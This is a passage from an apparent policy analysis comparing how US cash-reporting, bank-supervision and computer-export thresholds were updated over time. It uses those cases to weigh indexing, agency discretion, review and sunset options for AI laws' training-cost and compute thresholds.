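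The 2024 bill let the agency adjust the amounts without new regulations. An AI law with an inflation clause would need similar detail on who publishes the new figure, by what date, and whether a late adjustment makes up for missed years.

### Cash reports: more than fifty years at $10,000

Banks, casinos and similar businesses must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency. The Treasury chose that figure by regulation in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's auditing agency, puts the 1972 figure at about $72,880 in 2023 dollars. At 3 percent annual inflation since then, it would be about $80,000 in 2026.

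Filings rose 62 percent between fiscal years 2002 and 2023, from 12.9 million to 20.9 million. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported 20.5 million for fiscal 2024. Inflation probably explains part of the rise, but GAO also points to software that is better at adding up a customer's separate transactions. The threshold strongly affects the number of filings. GAO found that adjusting it for inflation would have cut filings by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. Even a $20,000 threshold would have cut the 2023 total by 65 percent, to about 7.3 million.

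The cost of these reports is uncertain. GAO used FinCEN's estimates to calculate a cost of about $3.40 per report, but some banks and credit unions put the cost per report at $10 to $81. For 20.9 million reports, the total would be between $71 million and $1.7 billion a year. In 2023, law enforcement agencies opened fewer than 3 percent of the reports filed over the previous ten years.

Investigators still want to keep the old figure. An estimated 76 percent of the agencies GAO surveyed thought a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime. Their concern is reasonable. Agencies open a larger share of the reports on big transactions, but small transactions make up so many of the filings that more than half of the reports agencies open are for $20,000 or less.

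The Treasury can change the threshold without Congress. FinCEN studied the question in 2004 and asked for views again in 2019, but neither effort led to a change. Congress then ordered a review by January 2022, yet in December 2024 FinCEN was still promising to address GAO's recommendations as part of it. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said higher thresholds were under consideration, possibly varying with how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate (2025) would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years.

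FinCEN has used its discretion to lower the threshold in some places, but not to raise it. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes an order that requires check cashers, currency exchanges and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

Inflation makes a fixed revenue threshold such as SB 53's cover more companies over time, just as it makes the cash threshold cover more transactions. A fixed training-cost threshold instead covers fewer models whenever computing gets cheaper. Investigators benefit from an outdated cash threshold and defend it, but developers who had become exempt would be the ones defending an outdated training-cost threshold.

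### Bank supervision and the meaning of size

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 placed banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter federal supervision, including yearly stress tests. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide whether to apply stricter rules to groups with between $100 billion and $250 billion. Adjusting the original threshold for inflation would have raised it to only about $58 billion by then. Congress raised it much further because it had decided to supervise fewer banks closely.

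Supporters of the change argued that total assets are a crude measure of danger. A regional bank that takes deposits and lends to local businesses may threaten the financial system much less than a trading bank of the same size that owes money to dozens of other institutions. Opponents replied that several mid-sized banks can fail together if they have made the same mistake. The Federal Reserve's later rules combined size with other measures, such as reliance on short-term funding and cross-border business.

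Silicon Valley Bank failed under the new arrangement in March 2023, after its assets had grown from about $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers, the bank's supervisors and the looser rules that followed the 2018 law. That doesn't prove the old threshold would have saved the bank, because even under the new arrangement the Federal Reserve could apply stricter rules to a bank of that size.

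Legislators working on AI have had much the same argument about whether size indicates danger, but they measure size in computing operations or dollars rather than assets. The bank's growth also shows that a company that triples in size within two years can outgrow the assumptions behind its supervision before a regulator finishes a review, and AI laboratories can grow faster than that.

### Export limits on computers

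In the 1990s, American companies needed a license to sell powerful computers to many countries. The government set the licensing thresholds in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of a machine's speed. Ordinary machines kept overtaking these thresholds, a weakness shared by any threshold set as a fixed quantity of computing.

The table shows how the limit changed for civilian buyers in "Tier 3", a group of countries including China and Russia that the United States considered risky but did not embargo. An exporter needed an individual license for anything above the limit.

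| When the government raised it | New limit (MTOPS) | Compared with early 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 7,000 | 1 |
| Summer 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 | 2.9 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 4 times |
| Early 2001 | 85,000 | 12 times |

The summer 1999 figures come from the Federal Register (1999), the US government's official journal, and the August 2000 figure comes from the Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002). Limits for related software and technology also rose. The Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) gives "rapid advances" in high-performance computing as a reason for one of those increases.

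In July 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review the limits every six months. Congress made this harder by requiring a report and a waiting period before some changes took effect. The speed above which exporters had to give the government advance notice rose from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS, but only about 180 days after the president reported to Congress. The wait was as long as the review cycle, so the next increase was due by the time the previous one took effect. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days.

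In December 2003 the government again raised the speed threshold for its main controls, from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). A single H100 chip is thousands of times faster than the new threshold.

By then the unit was also out of date. After a 2004 assessment by the Departments of Defense and Energy, the government concluded that the MTOPS formula could not keep up with changes in computer design. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the formula gave similar scores to systems built from cheap, widely available processors and to specialised machines that mattered more for national security. Buyers could also connect ordinary exported computers into clusters, which the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers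 and Export Control Policy* treats as high-performance computers.

The replacement, called adjusted peak performance, gave more weight to the specialised machines, but its limit still needed updating. The countries that coordinate these controls raised it at a meeting in December 2015, and the president reported the change to Congress the following June, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*.

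The MTOPS limit is the nearest precedent for falling compute prices because computer performance changed much faster than the economy. Merger sizes and company revenues grow by a few percent a year, so an ordinary index can keep up with them. If the 7,000 MTOPS limit had risen by 3 percent a year, it would have reached about 7,400 by early 2001, when the actual limit was 85,000.

As computers improved, a fixed limit on computer speed covered cheaper and cheaper machines, so officials had to keep raising it. A fixed limit on price would have let faster machines through without any action by officials. A fixed training-cost threshold works the same way, exempting larger training runs as prices fall. Whether that is an advantage depends on why the government wanted to raise the speed limit.

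Export thresholds for computers were raised mainly because foreign buyers could get the machines anyway, and there is little point in requiring a license for something sold in shops everywhere. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI safety duties, because a state can require a developer to publish a safety plan however easy it is to rent chips. The export record shows that a fixed computing threshold needs frequent review, but it is weak evidence that an AI threshold should rise each time hardware improves.

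### Staying just below the line

Updating a threshold also changes the size at which companies have a reason to stop growing. Economists check whether firms stay below a threshold by counting them in narrow size bands. If the rule has no effect on size, the counts should change smoothly from one band to the next. An unusual cluster just below the threshold with a gap above it, which economists call bunching, suggests that firms are limiting their growth or adjusting the figures they report.

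The French labor rules that begin at 50 employees give one of the clearest cases of firms clustering just below a legal threshold. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found this cluster in data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. They estimated that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor.

The merger threshold has a similar effect even though it changes every year. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) studied drug companies that bought a potential competitor and then stopped developing its product. These purchases were disproportionately common just below the size at which companies had to notify the government. Indexing keeps a threshold's real value steady, but it doesn't stop companies from aiming just below it.

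People also try to stay under the threshold for reporting cash. A customer who splits $18,000 into two deposits of $9,000 to avoid a report commits a federal crime called structuring. Financial institutions reported more than 500,000 suspected cases in 2023, according to GAO. Many bank representatives told GAO that some customers cancel or split transactions simply because they dislike giving personal details, so avoiding a threshold doesn't prove that someone has anything serious to hide.

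How much bunching an AI threshold would cause depends on what a company gains by staying below it and how easily the company can control the figure it reports. A company that hires 49 people instead of 50 gives up a worker, but a developer might be able to report a training cost of $98 million instead of $104 million just by choosing a different rental index. A training-cost threshold therefore seems more prone to bunching than a headcount or revenue threshold, although no developer has yet had to comply with one long enough to confirm this.

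Researchers also couldn't use the French method to find out. It needs data on thousands of firms, but perhaps only five American developers have trained models near or above the legal thresholds. If one of them reported a cost of $98 million, a regulator would have to examine the developer's calculation, because there would be no statistical pattern to compare it with.

### Who does the updating

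These cases suggest five ways to change a threshold.

| Method | Example | When the figure can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Merger notices | Every year | Follows only what the index measures |
| Agency discretion | $10,000 cash reports | Whenever the agency acts | The agency may never act |
| Scheduled review | Computer exports from 1999 | Every six months, plus any waiting period | Takes staff and may end without a change |
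| Sunset | $1,000 cash reports near the border | At least every 180 days | Needs constant renewal |
| New legislation | Bank supervision | When Congress agrees | Slow, and may come as one large jump |

A sunset clause makes a threshold expire on a set date. FinCEN's border orders last at most 180 days, so the agency has to decide twice a year whether the $1,000 figure is still worthwhile. When an order expires, the ordinary $10,000 threshold applies again. An AI law would need a similar fallback. If only the $100 million half of a paired test expired, the remaining compute test would cover more models, and developers would have to campaign for renewal. People who wanted regulation would have to campaign instead if the whole definition expired, because the law would then cover nobody.

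Arnold and colleagues call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They warned California's working group in 2025 that "without key champions, updating mechanisms will likely be left out". They attribute this to legislators' worries that companies won't be able to plan, that an agency will extend the law far beyond its original purpose, and that a state agency won't have the expertise to choose a good figure.

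Arnold and colleagues use SB 1047 as an example, writing that its final draft had no updating mechanism apart from an inflation adjustment. That is true of the $100 million figure but not of the compute thresholds, which a state agency would have updated. The bill didn't let the agency change the dollar figure, which mattered most to startups, and this seems to reflect the fear of overreach that they describe.

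The older laws support part of their argument. After Congress tied the merger threshold to GNP, nobody had to campaign for the yearly increases. But champions aren't enough by themselves. Banks have pressed for a higher threshold for cash reports, and investigators have resisted. The hard part is getting an adjustment mechanism into the law at the start, before people have an interest in keeping the old figure.

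Arnold and colleagues suggest ways to make legislators more comfortable with letting an agency update a threshold. A law can set regular review dates, list the evidence the agency must consider and require notice to affected companies. It can also include a purpose clause that limits how far the agency may go, for example by confining the law to models among the most advanced in at least one field. Under such a clause, an agency could lower a $100 million threshold to cover a dangerous model that cost $60 million to train, but it could not extend the law to every company with a chatbot.

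They also recommend giving the agency enough data and staff. For a training-cost threshold, the agency would need current prices for renting computing power and reports on training runs below the threshold. Without those reports, it would know least about the models it was deciding whether to cover.

### Which index would suit a training-cost threshold

An index for a training-cost threshold could follow consumer prices, national output or a measure more closely tied to AI. The table shows how each would change a $100 million threshold over four years, using the earlier example in which the price of 10^18 operations falls from $1 to 25 cents over that period. The calculations use 3 percent inflation, the merger threshold's 4.6 percent growth rate and fourfold annual growth in the size of the largest training run.

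| What the figure follows | Threshold after four years | Operations that buys |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 million | 4 × 10^26 |
| Consumer prices | $113 million | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| National output | $120 million | 4.8 × 10^26 |
| Price of computing | $25 million | 10^26 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $6.4 billion | 2.6 × 10^28 |
| Cost of matching a fixed level of capability | $500,000 | 2 × 10^24 |

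Consumer prices remain the natural index for a threshold meant to exempt small companies. Indexing to national output instead would exempt slightly larger companies each year, but that difference is small compared with the effect of cheaper computing.

An index of computing prices would keep the threshold at the same number of operations, but a legislature that wants this can write 10^26 operations into the law and avoid arguing about which rental prices belong in an index.

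Indexing the threshold to the cost of the largest run would be worse. In the example, that run costs $50 million at the start, so a $100 million threshold that grew at the same rate would always be twice the cost of the largest run and never cover anyone. Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest run's cost would avoid this, but someone would have to know that cost.

The last row of the table shows the threshold if algorithms become fifty times more efficient in four years. A threshold that fell this quickly would keep covering models with a given capability, but it would also apply to developers with a budget of $500,000. No official body publishes an index of algorithmic efficiency, and the estimates vary too widely for a law to use one to adjust its threshold automatically. A regulator would do better to test models and change the threshold when the results justify it.

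A legislature that keeps a dollar floor to protect small companies could therefore index it to consumer prices and let an agency lower it, within a stated limit, if models that are cheap to train turn out to be dangerous. The agency would have to make that judgment because a price index doesn't measure what models can do.

A revenue threshold is easier to index, as California's privacy law shows. But SB 53 and New York's law both use $500 million, and indexing only one would make them differ. If California alone adjusted for two years of 3 percent inflation, its threshold would rise to about $530 million. A developer with $515 million in revenue would then owe the full duties in New York but only the lighter ones in California.
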